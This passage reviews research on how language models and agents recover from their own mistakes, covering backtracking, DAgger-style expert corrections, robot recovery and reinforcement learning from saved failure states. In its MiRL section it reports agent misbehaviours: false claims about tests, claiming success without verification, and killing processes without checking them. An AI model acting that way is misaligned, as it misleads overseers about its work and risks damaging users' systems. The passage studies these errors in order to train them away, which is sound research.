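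Ye and colleagues also tested whether a model trained only on correct solutions could learn to correct itself through later fine-tuning. The model's average score was 91.8% before fine-tuning. With LoRA, a low-compute method that keeps the original weights fixed and adds small adjustments, it ranged from 85.2% to 92.9%. Fine-tuning all the weights raised it to 96.9%, but required as many additional tokens as the original pretraining. They conclude that models should learn to correct themselves during pretraining.

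Detecting mistakes was easier to add. A small detector that reads the model's internal state could tell with 99% accuracy whether a quantity was ready to calculate. But letting the model rewrite each step the detector flagged raised accuracy on the 23-operation problems only from about 78% to 80%. Ye and colleagues take this as evidence that correction is a separate skill. However, only about 60% of the model's actual mistakes could be detected from its internal state. A perfect detector improved the results considerably, so missed mistakes partly explain the small gain.

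Real maths texts rarely contain labelled mistakes, so Ye and colleagues simulated them by taking a later step from a correct solution and inserting its opening too early. Doing this at 10% of steps raised the average to 95.5%, but doing it at 50% lowered it to 74.6%.

### Returning to the last usable step

In those experiments, the correction always comes immediately after the mistake. In many tasks, though, a wrong step looks fine until much later, and the model then has to work out how far to go back. In the spreadsheet run, the agent discovers the empty March column at step 23. The last usable point is just after step 5, so going back one step wouldn't help, and starting again would waste five good steps.

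Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Fail, Recover*, train models to find that point. Their system, Pyligent, works in three stages:

1. Fine-tune a model on correct solutions, written as numbered steps.
2. Let the model continue from various points in those solutions while an exact checker marks the branches that fail.
3. Fine-tune the model on the resulting examples. For a failed branch, the target is an instruction to return to the last good step, with the reason.

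When the trained model backtracks, the software deletes the abandoned steps from the model's context. In most of the experiments, the software leaves a short note about what failed so that the model doesn't repeat the mistake.

The clearest test is a maze-like network of points. The model sees only the exits from its current position, so a permitted move can lead to a dead end several moves later. A model with 0.6 billion parameters, given 300 training examples, solved 76.5% of the networks when trained with Pyligent and 3.8% when trained on correct paths alone. With Pyligent, 47.7% of its backtracks went to exactly the right point. In this test, the model can see when it has reached a dead end, so it mainly has to learn where to return.

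Gains were smaller in other tasks. On small Sudoku puzzles of mixed difficulty, success rose from 65% to 82%. In Blocksworld, where the model plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks, it rose from 29.4% to 50.4%. (The abstract gives this gain as 13 points, but the results table shows 21.) Little of the Blocksworld gain seems to come from backtracking. Beresnev and colleagues report that backtracks helped with just over 11% of the nearly 700 tasks that the Pyligent model alone solved, and that only 14.4% of its backtracks reached exactly the right point.

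More practice on failures did not reliably help either. Tripling the number of passes over the failed branches in Sudoku improved the backtracks but usually lowered the share of puzzles solved. In Blocksworld, the untrained model backtracked 114 times per task and solved nothing. A model can evidently learn the form of a recovery without being able to use it. All these tasks have exact checkers for training, and going back only means deleting text, as in the maths experiments.

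### Mistakes that models correct only in other people's text

Models sometimes fail to correct an error because of where it appears. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed the same wrong statement either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished response. When a user wrote that 1 + 1 is 3, a model explained that the answer is 2, but when the same statement was in its own response, it stopped without correcting it.

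Tsui calls this the self-correction blind spot and defines it as

1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's own text ÷ accuracy after the same error in the user's text)

For example, a model that reaches the right answer 36.3% of the time after its own error and 55.6% of the time after a user's error has a blind spot of 35%. Fourteen open models without reasoning training had an average blind spot of 64.5% on tests ranging from trivial questions to multi-step maths. The models could correct many of the same errors in a user's message, so they did not simply lack the knowledge.

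The figure overstates how much this matters in practice because it is based on inserted errors. When Tsui took real mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. The models could therefore have recognised at least that share of the mistakes they left uncorrected. For the rest, the test can't show whether the model lacked the knowledge or failed to use it.

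Adding the word "Wait" after an inserted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, with no training. Tsui suggests that models rarely use words like "Wait" about their own text because their training data contains few of them. In five ordinary fine-tuning datasets, the typical response contained no "Wait", "But" or similar word. In two datasets written by reasoning models, the median response contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other.

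Fine-tuning results support this explanation. Tsui trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with LoRA on 5,306 reasoning records, and its blind spot shrank by 76.0%. The improvement appeared on maths problems, although more than 98% of the records were not about maths. Ye and colleagues could not teach correction with LoRA, but their models had never been trained on corrections, whereas Llama had probably encountered many in pretraining and needed only to start using the skill. Tsui's tests also insert errors, while Ye and colleagues measure accuracy from a clean start.

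Reasoning models have a small or even negative blind spot on average. Qwen3-32B reached the right answer after an inserted error in 4.5% of cases with reasoning off, 79.3% with "Wait" added, and 89.4% with reasoning on. Von Recum and colleagues likewise found that reasoning models usually recover from one altered step.

More recent work suggests that part of the gap remains in some reasoning models. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) put a wrong claim in a model's earlier thoughts and asked the model to check its work. In other versions, they repeated the claim word for word but labelled it as a user's message, a tool's result or a memory entry. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, the most effective label significantly increased how often the model explicitly rejected the claim, by 23 to 93 percentage points. They classify two of the models as reasoning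 models. When the claim was in its own thoughts, gpt-oss-20B already rejected it 76.7% of the time, and no label made a significant difference. Qwen3-30B rejected it 53.3% of the time, and only the memory label helped, by 30 points.

Repeating a claim also draws attention to it, which could explain some of the increase, but the label clearly matters too. For Llama-3.3-70B on maths problems, repeating the claim as a tool's result raised the rejection rate by 3 points, while repeating it as a memory entry raised the rate by 87 points. Each test used only 30 problems and counted only explicit rejections. Chen, Su and colleagues found that models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the wrong claim, so the relabelling exposed errors more than it improved answers. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) looks for such silent corrections by inserting an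 arithmetic error and checking both the later reasoning and the final answer.

### When a second look helps

Current models can improve their answers without special training or outside feedback, but mainly on tasks where checking is easy. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) prompted several recent models to revise their answers. The largest gains came on SAT problems, which require finding true and false values that satisfy a logical formula. These values are hard to find but can be checked by substitution. Revision removed an average of 66% of the errors on these problems, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong.

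On broader reasoning and knowledge tests, models changed up to 13.25% of their answers from right to wrong when revising. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that rate on one set of multiple-choice questions, where it corrected 12.75% of its answers. It also did worse after revision in Codenames, a word game with no single right clue, where it replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns. Across the subtasks of one reasoning benchmark, Stav and colleagues found larger gains where answers were easier to verify (a correlation of 0.65), though language models rated how verifiable each subtask was.

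The balance between corrected and spoiled answers also depends on how good the first answers are. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, f the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and b the share of right answers that it spoils. Revision changes accuracy by

(1 − a)f − ab

Revision raises accuracy only if f/b is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is the share of first answers that are right, f is the share of wrong answers the model corrects, and b is the share of right answers it changes to wrong ones. When half the first answers are right, f has to be greater than b. When 90% are right, f has to be more than nine times b. On MATH, the model trained with SCoRe corrected 14.5% of its wrong answers and changed 2.3% of its right ones to wrong, a ratio of about six. If those rates stayed the same on problems where 90% of its first answers were right, revision would lower its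 accuracy by about 0.6 percentage points.

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right faces a much stricter requirement. To improve its accuracy by reviewing every step, it would have to fix wrong steps at more than 99 times the rate at which it spoiled right ones. It might do this when comparing the March figures in the workbook with those in the email, because any difference is easy to see. It is less likely to do so when judging whether the summary emphasises the right trends.

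## Expert corrections of a student agent's mistakes

Self-correction training depends on the model finding good repairs by itself. Alternatively, an expert, either a stronger model or a person, can take over after the model being trained (the student) makes a mistake, and show how to repair it.

### Why copying an expert goes wrong over many steps

Behaviour cloning fine-tunes a student on an expert's complete runs. This leads to covariate shift, a mismatch between training and use, because the student's mistakes take it into states the expert never reached. The mismatch can grow, since an unfamiliar state makes another mistake more likely.

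Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting penalty can grow with the square of the task's length. Let T be the number of steps, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the chance that the student departs from the expert in a state taken from the expert's own runs. Over T steps, the chance of a first departure is at most Tε. After it, the student may do badly on every remaining step, which costs at most T. The extra cost compared with the expert is therefore at most

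Tε × T = T²ε

With 200 steps and an ε of 0.1%, the student departs from the expert in at most one run in five, but the bound allows an average extra loss of 40 steps. Doubling the length of the task quadruples the bound. The loss does grow quadratically in some problems, so no proof can rule this out in general.

### DAgger

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed collecting the training data in the states the student actually reaches. Their algorithm is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

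1. Train a first student on the expert's runs.
2. Let the student act, and record every state it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action it would take in each of those states.
4. Add these answers to all the earlier data, train a new student on the whole collection, and return to step 2.

DAgger was tested on two video games. In a kart race on a track floating in space, more laps by a human expert did not reduce the student's falls, because the laps were very similar and didn't show how to recover from mistakes. With DAgger, the student stopped falling off after 15 rounds of training. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. A student that copied it often got stuck against obstacles, while DAgger's students eventually learned to get free because later rounds included those positions.

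The guarantee for DAgger replaces T²ε with

uTε + a constant

Here ε is the error rate of the best available policy on the states collected over all the rounds. The new quantity, u, is the most that one wrong action can add to the remaining cost if the expert takes over immediately. If the expert always needs five extra steps to get back on track, u is 5. In the 200-step example, the main term is then 1 instead of 40.

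The linear bound therefore assumes that mistakes are repairable. If the student deletes the only copy of a file, even the expert can't recover, so u may be as large as T, which makes the bound quadratic again. The bound also assumes that the student could learn a policy that imitates the expert well in all the collected states, including those reached through mistakes. The number of rounds it requires is roughly proportional to uT, which would mean hundreds of rounds for a long task, while the language-model experiments below use between one and five.

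### When plain imitation avoids the quadratic penalty

The quadratic penalty is a worst case, and a student can sometimes avoid it without any corrections. Suppose the expert always takes the same action in the same state, and the student chooses among M possible policies, one of which is the expert's. The student picks a policy that matches n complete expert runs at every step. If each run counts as a single example, standard learning theory gives a bound on the chance that this policy departs from the expert anywhere in a new run. With probability 1 − δ, that chance is at most

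ln(M/δ) / n

The length of the task doesn't appear in this expression. The penalty for a departure is still at most T, so the overall penalty is at most T × ln(M/δ)/n, which grows only linearly with T. The quadratic penalty comes back if the student learns a separate rule for each step, because ln M then grows with T too. A language model uses the same weights at every step, which favours the linear case.

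The argument fails if the student can't represent the expert's policy. A model with 7 billion parameters probably can't reproduce every decision of a much larger one, no matter how many expert runs it trains on. So the theory doesn't determine how much covariate shift harms language-model agents.

### On-policy expert corrections

*Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer) gives two reasons why plain DAgger is awkward for these agents. The expert only suggests single actions and never finishes the task, so there is no complete expert repair to test. Querying the expert at every step also means reprocessing the history each time, which takes a lot of compute.

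Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, switch from student to expert just once per run. They apply the method to software agents that fix bugs in real code:

1. Draw a switching point at random, with every turn from 0 to 30 equally likely.
2. Let the student work on the bug until that turn. Discard the run if the student submits a patch before then.
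3. Hand the task to the expert. The harness keeps the whole history but rewrites it in the expert's usual format. Nobody tells the expert that another model did the earlier work.
4. Let the expert finish and submit a patch.
5. Run the project's unit tests, and discard the run if any test fails.
6. Discard runs with an identical action three times in a row or at least 20 consecutive file reads.
7. Fine-tune the student on the expert's turns, with loss masking on its own.

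In one of their training examples, a tool that checks configuration files was ignoring a setting when the user wrote it as a list. The student spent 29 turns searching and reading the same three files in small pieces, over and over. The expert took over, read the rest of one file and saw that the code accepted only a single piece of text. It wrote a script to reproduce the bug, changed the code in several places and ran the tests. (The student reads files more than 20 times in a row in this run, so the filter in step 6, as described, should have removed it.)

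### Results on software tasks

The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports. Lauffer and colleagues report that training with their corrections beat behaviour cloning by a relative 14% for a 7-billion-parameter student and 13% for a 32-billion-parameter one. The 13% figure matches a comparison using nearly equal amounts of data. The larger student solved 39.0% of the tasks when trained on 961 corrections and 961 complete expert runs. When trained on 2,000 complete expert runs, it solved 23 fewer tasks, which works out to 34.4%.

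The larger student had already trained on 2,000 runs by its expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These are its results after further training:

| Further training of the 32B student | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 complete expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 corrections and 961 complete expert runs | 39.0% |
| 961 corrections and 2,000 complete expert runs | 40.0% |
| Corrections without the repetition filter | 36.4% |
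| Corrections without loss masking | 31.8% |

The mixture worked better than either kind of data alone, though the gain was modest. The model trained on the best mixture solved 20 more of the 500 tasks than the model trained on 3,000 expert runs. The final 7B model solved 20.8% of tasks, compared with 15.2% for SWE-smith-LM-7B, an earlier model trained by behaviour cloning on fewer runs.

Loss masking had a much larger effect. Without it, the 32B student scored almost the same as before training. Training on the student's own complete runs made the 32B model worse, even though all those runs had passed the tests. Masking barely mattered in Ye and colleagues' artificial maths problems, but the mistakes there were single false starts that the model dropped at once. An agent's unmasked turns can include long stretches of poor work that happened not to prevent success. The 7B student, tested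 on the smaller SWE-bench Lite, scored 17% with or without masking.

The repetition filter removed only 3.6% of the runs for the larger student and 8.5% for the smaller one. Leaving those runs in lowered the larger student's score by 3.6 points. The smaller student scored 11% with them and 17% without them, compared with 13.3% before the extra training. Lauffer and colleagues explain that dozens of nearly identical actions have a disproportionate influence on training. Masking should remove the student's repeated actions from training, so some of the harm may come from experts that continue a loop the student started. The smaller student's expert was a 32B open model, a type prone to such loops.

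### Measuring the drift between student and expert

Lauffer and colleagues also measured covariate shift directly. They had each model attempt each of 10 bugs 50 times. They then used a text-embedding model, which gives similar texts similar vectors, to convert the history up to each turn into a vector of 4,096 numbers. Finally, they fitted one bell-shaped distribution to the student's vectors and another to the expert's, and calculated the Fréchet distance between the two, which grows as their averages or spreads diverge.

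The distance between the students' runs and the expert's dipped until about turn 10, rose steeply until turn 30, and then rose more slowly. Distances between the expert's runs stayed low, so normal variation among long runs does not fully explain the increase. The 7B and 32B students drifted by similar amounts, although both had trained on the expert's runs.

This is good evidence that the histories diverge, but the size of the gap is hard to interpret. Each fit used only ten vectors, and ten bugs are a small sample. The histories can also drift apart without any mistakes, for example when the student reads the tests before the code and the expert reads the code first.

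### Mixing student and teacher turn by turn

Lauffer and colleagues mostly collected their corrections in a single pass, so the student's openings became outdated as training changed the student. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) stay closer to the original algorithm. They collect new runs in five rounds of 512 tasks each, and randomly choose whether the student or the teacher acts on each turn. The teacher labels every state with its preferred action, even when the student acts, and the student trains on all of these labels.

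In the spreadsheet example, the student might be about to type March's figures into the February column. The teacher's label for that state is to use the March column. If the student is acting at that step, its wrong action is still carried out, and the teacher's label for the next state might be to undo it. A single mistake can therefore produce one training example for avoiding the error and another for repairing it.

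Li and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, using a 30-billion-parameter coding model as the teacher. They tested the trained models on the 466 SWE-bench Verified tasks that ran on their system.

| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's successful runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
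| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Student and teacher mixed turn by turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The method in the fifth row resembles that of Lauffer and colleagues, except that the teacher also labels the student's opening turns. Turn-by-turn mixing scored 2.5 to 2.8 points higher than the fifth-row method, a difference of about a dozen tasks.

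The baselines had less data in some cases. Fine-tuning used only the 684 teacher runs that passed the tests, while the mixed method could use up to 2,560 runs, as long as each ended in a valid submission. GRPO used a separate set of 293 tasks. The mixed method also did better with matched amounts of training data, which partly reduces the concern that its advantage came from having more data. On 100 of the test tasks, the 4B student reached 26% with mixing, while fine-tuning on teacher runs peaked at 20% and then fell to 19%.

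Mixing also kept the student closer to its teacher. Li and colleagues had students work alone on 100 tasks and measured how much their choices differed from the teacher's in the states they reached. With ordinary fine-tuning, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. With mixing, it fell to about 0.10 and stayed there.

The teacher took every turn in the first round, 80% in the second and 60% in each of the other three. At 60%, the chance that the student acts five times in a row from any given turn is about 1%. The student therefore had little practice acting alone for long stretches, and the teacher would usually get a chance to correct an obvious mistake within a step or two. An error that the teacher also overlooked could still persist.

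Li and colleagues conclude that the method improves recovery, but they didn't count recoveries in their behavioural analysis. Instead, a language model read each failed run and assigned it one main cause. Syntax or runtime errors were the main cause in 15.9% of the mixed student's failed runs with a submitted patch, compared with 20.3% after fine-tuning on teacher runs. The mixed student may have repaired more broken code or written less of it.

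They also report that repetitive loops accounted for 22.7% of failures among runs with no submission with mixing, and 44.3% with on-policy distillation. But by their own figures, only about ten runs with mixing and seven with distillation ended without a submission. Neither percentage is possible with so few runs, so this comparison is unreliable.

### Returning to a familiar state first

Robotics offers a clearer separation between repairing a mistake and pressing on with the task. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RaC*, trained two-armed robots on jobs such as putting a shirt on a hanger. A person watches the robot work and takes control with a virtual-reality handset when a failure looks likely. In HG-DAgger, an earlier method of this kind, the person simply completes the step from wherever the robot is. RaC adds two rules:

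- **Recover, then correct.** The person first moves the robot back to a position that was common in the original demonstrations, and then completes the current subtask. A heat map on the screen shows where those positions are.
- **End the episode.** The run stops as soon as the person has finished the subtask.

If the robot fails to scoop up a burger with a spatula, for example, the person backs the spatula away to the usual starting area and then scoops. Backing away undoes progress, so an expert who aimed only to finish quickly might not demonstrate it.

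Hu, Wu and colleagues argue that returning is easier to learn than the subtask itself. Many positions above a shirt are good enough to start from, but the hanger has to go into the collar precisely. A robot that can return can also try again. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, each return after a failure succeeds with probability q, and the attempts are independent. With unlimited retries, the robot eventually succeeds with probability

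p / (1 − q(1 − p))

When p is 50%, a robot that never returns succeeds half the time. Even if the robot gets no better at the subtask itself, its success rate rises to 67% if returns work half the time and to 91% if they work 90% of the time.

The second rule keeps the practice short. Later subtasks would start from a state the person had partly created and the robot might never reach alone, so recording them would take up the person's time for little benefit. Software agents can't always stop so early, because the unit tests apply only to a finished patch.

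With 5 hours of data, the robot hung the shirt in 78.3% of 60 trials. (The *RaC* project page has a recording with 48 successes in 60, or 80%.) An earlier system, ALOHA Unleashed, reached 75% with about 89 hours of demonstrations, although on different equipment. On the same robot, RaC needed at most half as much data as training on complete demonstrations to reach similar performance, and it consistently beat HG-DAgger.

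In a simulated assembly task, people who followed the first rule recorded one to two frames of correction for every frame of recovery. Without the rule, the ratio started at three to one and rose to ten to one in later rounds. Ordinary demonstrations contain even less recovery. In a sample of DROID, a widely used robot dataset, only 3.7% of episodes had any.

Hu, Wu and colleagues also found that success rates rose along with the average number of recoveries in successful runs. They liken this to language models reasoning better when they reason for longer. But the trend is across successive rounds of training, and robots from later rounds had more data of every kind. It is therefore consistent with the retry explanation but doesn't show that the extra recoveries caused the extra successes.

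### Better recovery or better demonstrations?

An expert's corrections can teach a student agent to repair mistakes, or teach it ordinary skills in histories that look like its own. The two software studies measure success from a clean start, which either effect would raise, so this measure can't separate them.

Lauffer and colleagues show that the starting point of a demonstration matters. Their corrections and complete runs came from the same expert and a similar pool of tasks, and each correction probably contained fewer expert turns than a complete run. The gain at 32B is therefore unlikely to come from more or better expert data.

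There is less evidence that the student learned to recover. The switching point is random, so in many runs the expert may take over when nothing has gone wrong. In the configuration-file example, the student had wasted time but hadn't changed any code, so the expert had no damage to undo.

If the gain came from repairing mistakes, switching to the expert later should help more, because the student has had longer to make mistakes. Lauffer and colleagues trained on equal numbers of corrections from three ranges of turns. The share of tasks solved was 31.0% for switches in turns 0 to 6, 32.4% for turns 7 to 15, and 32.6% for turns 16 to 30. The results rise in the expected order, but the highest and lowest differ by only eight tasks.

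Their analysis of failures doesn't show that adding corrections helped the student escape loops more than expert runs alone did, even though their published example of a correction illustrates this problem. About 12% of the original student's failures ended with it stuck in a loop. This fell to about 9% after training on 3,000 expert runs and to about 10% with the best mixture of corrections and expert runs.

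RaC provides stronger evidence for recovery because it is compared with HG-DAgger, which also uses a human expert and the robot's own failures. The main differences are that RaC returns the robot to a familiar state and ends the episode early. In the simulated task, ending the episode early helped even without the return, so the return doesn't explain all of the improvement.

A direct test would put students trained on corrections and students trained on ordinary demonstrations in the same damaged states. The desktop experiment in CUA-Recovery did this with training sets of equal size, and the model trained on recoveries recognised more of the errors it inherited. Neither software study ran such a test.

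### What depends on a stronger expert

DAgger's guarantee is relative to the expert's performance, so it doesn't ensure that the student will surpass the expert. The expert also has to be good at the unusual task of finishing work that another agent has started badly. On the main set of training bugs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced a passing patch in 62.3% of the runs it took over from the 32B student. On an additional, harder set, the rate was 12%. Lauffer and colleagues discard the failed runs, so the student never sees a correction for the situations the expert couldn't fix.

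Li and colleagues keep any run with a valid submission, which retains harder cases but also includes labels from runs where the teacher was wrong. They acknowledge that the quality and cost of the teacher may limit the method. But the method works with commercial models that provide only their output, whereas on-policy distillation requires the teacher's probabilities.

Experts may also overlook the student's errors. When Lauffer and colleagues rewrite the history in the expert's format, the student's mistakes look like the expert's own. Tsui found that models without reasoning training correct far fewer errors in their own text than in a user's. The expert might correct more errors if told that a weaker model did the earlier work, though Lauffer and colleagues did not try this.

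Developers of the most capable models have no stronger model to use as the expert. Lauffer and colleagues suggest using human experts, giving an expert model more computation, or giving it privileged information such as a hint. With a hint about what went wrong, a model might be able to serve as its own expert.

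## Reinforcement learning from saved failure states

A model can also learn to repair its mistakes without an expert. Researchers save the state from one of its failed attempts, let the model continue from there many times, and reinforce the successful continuations. Failure-prefix conditioning does this in maths, where the saved state is only text. An agent's failure can also involve files, database records and running programs, which researchers have to restore before the agent can try again.

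### From one failure to a group of attempts

For the quarterly workbook, researchers would rebuild the file and the agent's history as they were just after step 6, let the current model continue from there 16 times, and check each finished workbook. GRPO would then compare the 16 results and update the model only on the actions it took after step 6.

If this error appears in 5% of full runs, sixteen fresh runs contain 0.8 cases on average, with a 44% chance of none and a 37% chance of exactly one. A single case teaches the model little about recovery because there is no second response to the same error to compare it with. Sixteen restarts from the error provide sixteen responses to compare.

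Restarting saves less when the error comes early in a long task. If the error is at step 6 of 200, every restart still has to run almost the whole task before a verifier can check the result.

### Practising on failed tool calls

In the simplest version for agents, the saved state is the conversation up to a failed tool call. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues use such states in *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO*. They found that small models rarely recover from a failed call. On BFCL v4 Multi-Turn, a test of tool use over several turns, Qwen3-8B completed 17% to 23% of the tasks in which it had made an error, depending on the category, while Claude Sonnet 4 completed 40% to 57%. In a typical failure, an agent tries to cancel a flight after check-in and learns that the booking's status doesn't allow it. It then invents a "force" option and repeats the call after the tool rejects it.

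The training set has 630 examples, each consisting of a conversation and the correct next step. The model makes eight attempts at each example and learns from them through ordinary GRPO. Any attempt that has an invalid format or doesn't fully match the correct call becomes a new training case, which contains the conversation, the failed call and an error message. The model then makes a new group of attempts from that point, and GRPO scores them against each other. The method's name refers to fission because one failure produces a group of recovery attempts.

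Malformed calls get a fixed error message, like a parser's. A separate model, the error simulator, writes the messages for all other failed calls. It is Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned on about 2,000 examples with messages written by Claude Sonnet 4. The simulator receives both the failed call and the correct one, and has to describe the fault as a real tool might, without revealing the answer. Two annotators judged 96 of 100 sampled messages free of leaks. The standard seems lenient, though, since one message that Zhang and colleagues present as acceptable states that a parameter "expects value OPEN".

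No tools run during this training. The correctness reward depends on how closely the function names and arguments match the reference call, so the model never has to undo the effects of a failed call. The tests are more realistic because the tools do run. The table shows the percentage of tasks that Qwen3-8B completed on BFCL and on two customer-service benchmarks, TAU-Bench and TAU2-Bench. Dr.GRPO is the GRPO variant that Kim and colleagues used for maths.

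| Training | BFCL v4 Multi-Turn | TAU retail | TAU airline | TAU2 retail | TAU2 airline | TAU2 telecom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.75 | 35.7 | 23.2 | 29.8 | 28.0 | 40.0 |
| GRPO | 42.75 | 39.1 | 36.0 | 28.1 | 26.0 | 52.5 |
| Dr.GRPO | 44.88 | 47.0 | 28.0 | 39.5 | 34.0 | 35.0 |
| Fission-GRPO | 46.75 | 51.3 | 40.0 | 36.8 | 32.0 | 55.0 |

Fission-GRPO beat ordinary GRPO in every column of the results table, but Dr.GRPO beat Fission-GRPO in two. The largest gain on the customer-service tests was for a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, which completed 37.4% of TAU retail tasks after Fission-GRPO training, compared with 20.0% after GRPO.

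On BFCL, the recovery rate (the success rate on tasks where the model had made an error) was 5.7 points higher than with GRPO. The improvement ranged from 11.8 points on long-context tasks to 0.3 points on tasks with missing parameters. The share of tasks completed without any error also rose by 1.75 points, so recoveries account for the remaining 2.25 points or so of the 4-point gain in overall accuracy.

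The simulator's specific messages raised accuracy more than the extra attempts did. When every failed call received the same generic message, accuracy on BFCL was 44.0%, 1.25 points above GRPO. Specific messages added another 2.75 points. Because the simulator has access to the correct call, some of that gain may come from the information in its messages. Additional training doesn't explain the result, since GRPO scored only 41.75% with as many updates as Fission-GRPO.

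An independent test gave mixed results. In *ReflectPO*, Li and Cai (2026) trained Qwen3 models with Fission-GRPO on different data and tested them on an earlier version of BFCL and on TAU2-Bench. After Fission-GRPO, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 42.0% overall, compared with 39.9% after GRPO. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 32.0%, below both GRPO (33.9%) and the untrained model (33.2%).

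### Replaying a coding agent's actions

To resume from a saved state, a coding agent needs the edited files as well as the conversation. In *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues rebuild both with a replay method called Prefix Sampling. The harness opens a fresh environment and feeds it the model's saved responses one by one. The environment runs each command again, which restores the code, the tool outputs and the history. The replay continues to the chosen starting point, and only then does the model generate anything new. The researchers need to store only text, which they estimate takes up at most 16 megabytes per batch.

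The model first tries to fix each bug eight times. If six or seven attempts pass, the harness replays the start of a failed attempt, which makes the task harder. If one or two pass, it replays the start of a successful attempt, which makes the task easier. The target success rate is 50%, for the same reason as in failure-prefix conditioning. A controller lengthens or shortens the replayed part as the model improves.

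Reinforcement learning from replayed openings needs loss masking too, because a reward for repairing the workbook would otherwise also reinforce the replayed mistake. Leaving out some technical terms, Prefix Sampling minimises

−Σᵢ Aᵢ Σₜ log π(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ), for t ≥ c

Here Aᵢ is the advantage of attempt i, aᵢₜ is the token at position t in that attempt, sᵢₜ is everything before that token, and c is the position of the first new token. The replayed tokens come before c, so the update neither reinforces nor penalizes them.

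On SWE-bench Verified, the set of real bug reports, Qwen3-14B trained this way matched ordinary training's best score of 27.4% in half the time, then peaked at 29.5%. Qwen3-32B reached about the same peak as ordinary training (42.2% against 42.6%) in roughly two thirds of the time. Part of the time saving came from not generating the replayed steps, which cut the 14B model's average training step from 1,597 to 1,405 seconds.

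Training from failed openings seems to account for much of the speedup. In a maths experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model converged after 110 training steps with both successful and failed openings, 186 with only successful ones, and 211 with none. Zhu and colleagues suggest that failed openings teach self-correction, but they report no separate measure of recovery. They also cut failed runs at a proportion of their length without locating the mistake, so some attempts that continue from these openings probably start before anything has gone wrong.

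### MiRL and recurring misbehaviours

Researchers can choose starting points more deliberately by first finding out which mistakes a model makes most often. Tian, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *MiRL*, did this for Qwen3.5-4B, a small model that works through a command line. They ran it twice in each of 2,017 practice environments. A stronger model, Qwen3.8-27B, checked every step and replaced the bad ones so that the run could continue and reveal later errors. Claude Opus 5 then sorted the 12,746 bad steps into types. Eight types recurred often enough to be worth targeting:

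| Misbehaviour | Share of bad steps | Share of environments |
|---|---|---|
| Makes false claims about tests | 15.4% | 46.7% |
| Repeats unnecessary checks | 11.5% | 42.2% |
| Retries without fixing the cause | 11.2% | 36.5% |
| Fails to produce runnable commands | 5.1% | 19.4% |
| Kills processes without checking their identities | 4.7% | 14.0% |
| Treats guesses as facts | 2.5% | 11.0% |
| Claims success without verification | 1.7% | 8.9% |
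| Prints a binary file as text | 1.4% | 6.9% |

Together these cover 52.1% of the bad steps. Most of the others depended on a detail of one task, such as the format of a particular log file, so learning to avoid them probably wouldn't help on other tasks.

Tian and colleagues selected 80 prefixes for each misbehaviour, 640 in total, each ending just before the bad step. To rebuild the state, they reran each prefix's commands in a fresh container, an isolated copy of the practice computer. They kept a prefix only if every command returned exactly the recorded output, which left only 219 prefixes from 189 environments.

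The model then practised from these prefixes, 16 attempts at a time. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if it passed the task's tests and Gemini 3.8 Flash judged that it had avoided the misbehaviour in its first five steps, and 0 otherwise. Rewarding attempts for passing the tests alone would reinforce lucky runs, such as those where the agent announces success without checking and happens to be right.

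The next table shows scores on two sets of command-line tasks as the parts of MiRL are added one at a time. TMax-4B is the same base model trained for much longer, with environments drawn from a pool of 14,600.

| Training | Terminal-Bench Lite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 189 random environments, from the start of each task | 43.4% | 17.6% |
| 189 environments with misbehaviours, from the start | 37.4% | 16.5% |
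| The same environments, from the prefixes | 45.3% | 18.0% |
| The same, with the reward for avoiding the misbehaviour (MiRL) | 51.8% | 21.3% |
| TMax-4B | 47.4% | 20.6% |

MiRL used about 26,200 runs, including those needed to identify the errors, or 35% of the estimated total for TMax-4B. Starting from the prefixes raised the Lite score by 7.9 points within the same environments. But these environments were unusually hard for the model, and the result was only 1.9 points better than ordinary training on randomly chosen environments. Most of MiRL's lead over ordinary training came from the stricter reward.

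MiRL's advantage over TMax-4B is clearer in cost than in ability. Both projects used Terminal-Bench Lite scores to choose their final model, so Terminal-Bench 2.1 is the fairer test. In 16 further evaluation runs on that benchmark, MiRL averaged 21.1% and TMax-4B averaged 20.2%, with standard errors of about 0.6 points. Tian and colleagues also trained each version only once.

### Avoiding a mistake or repairing it

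MiRL mainly teaches the agent to avoid errors, because its episodes start just before the error. In the workbook example, the agent would take over after step 5 and learn to type the March figures into the right column. The prefix wouldn't contain an earlier known error to repair, since the stronger model had already replaced any step it flagged. If the agent used the wrong column, noticed two steps later and restored everything, it would still earn no reward, because the misbehaviour had occurred within its first five steps.

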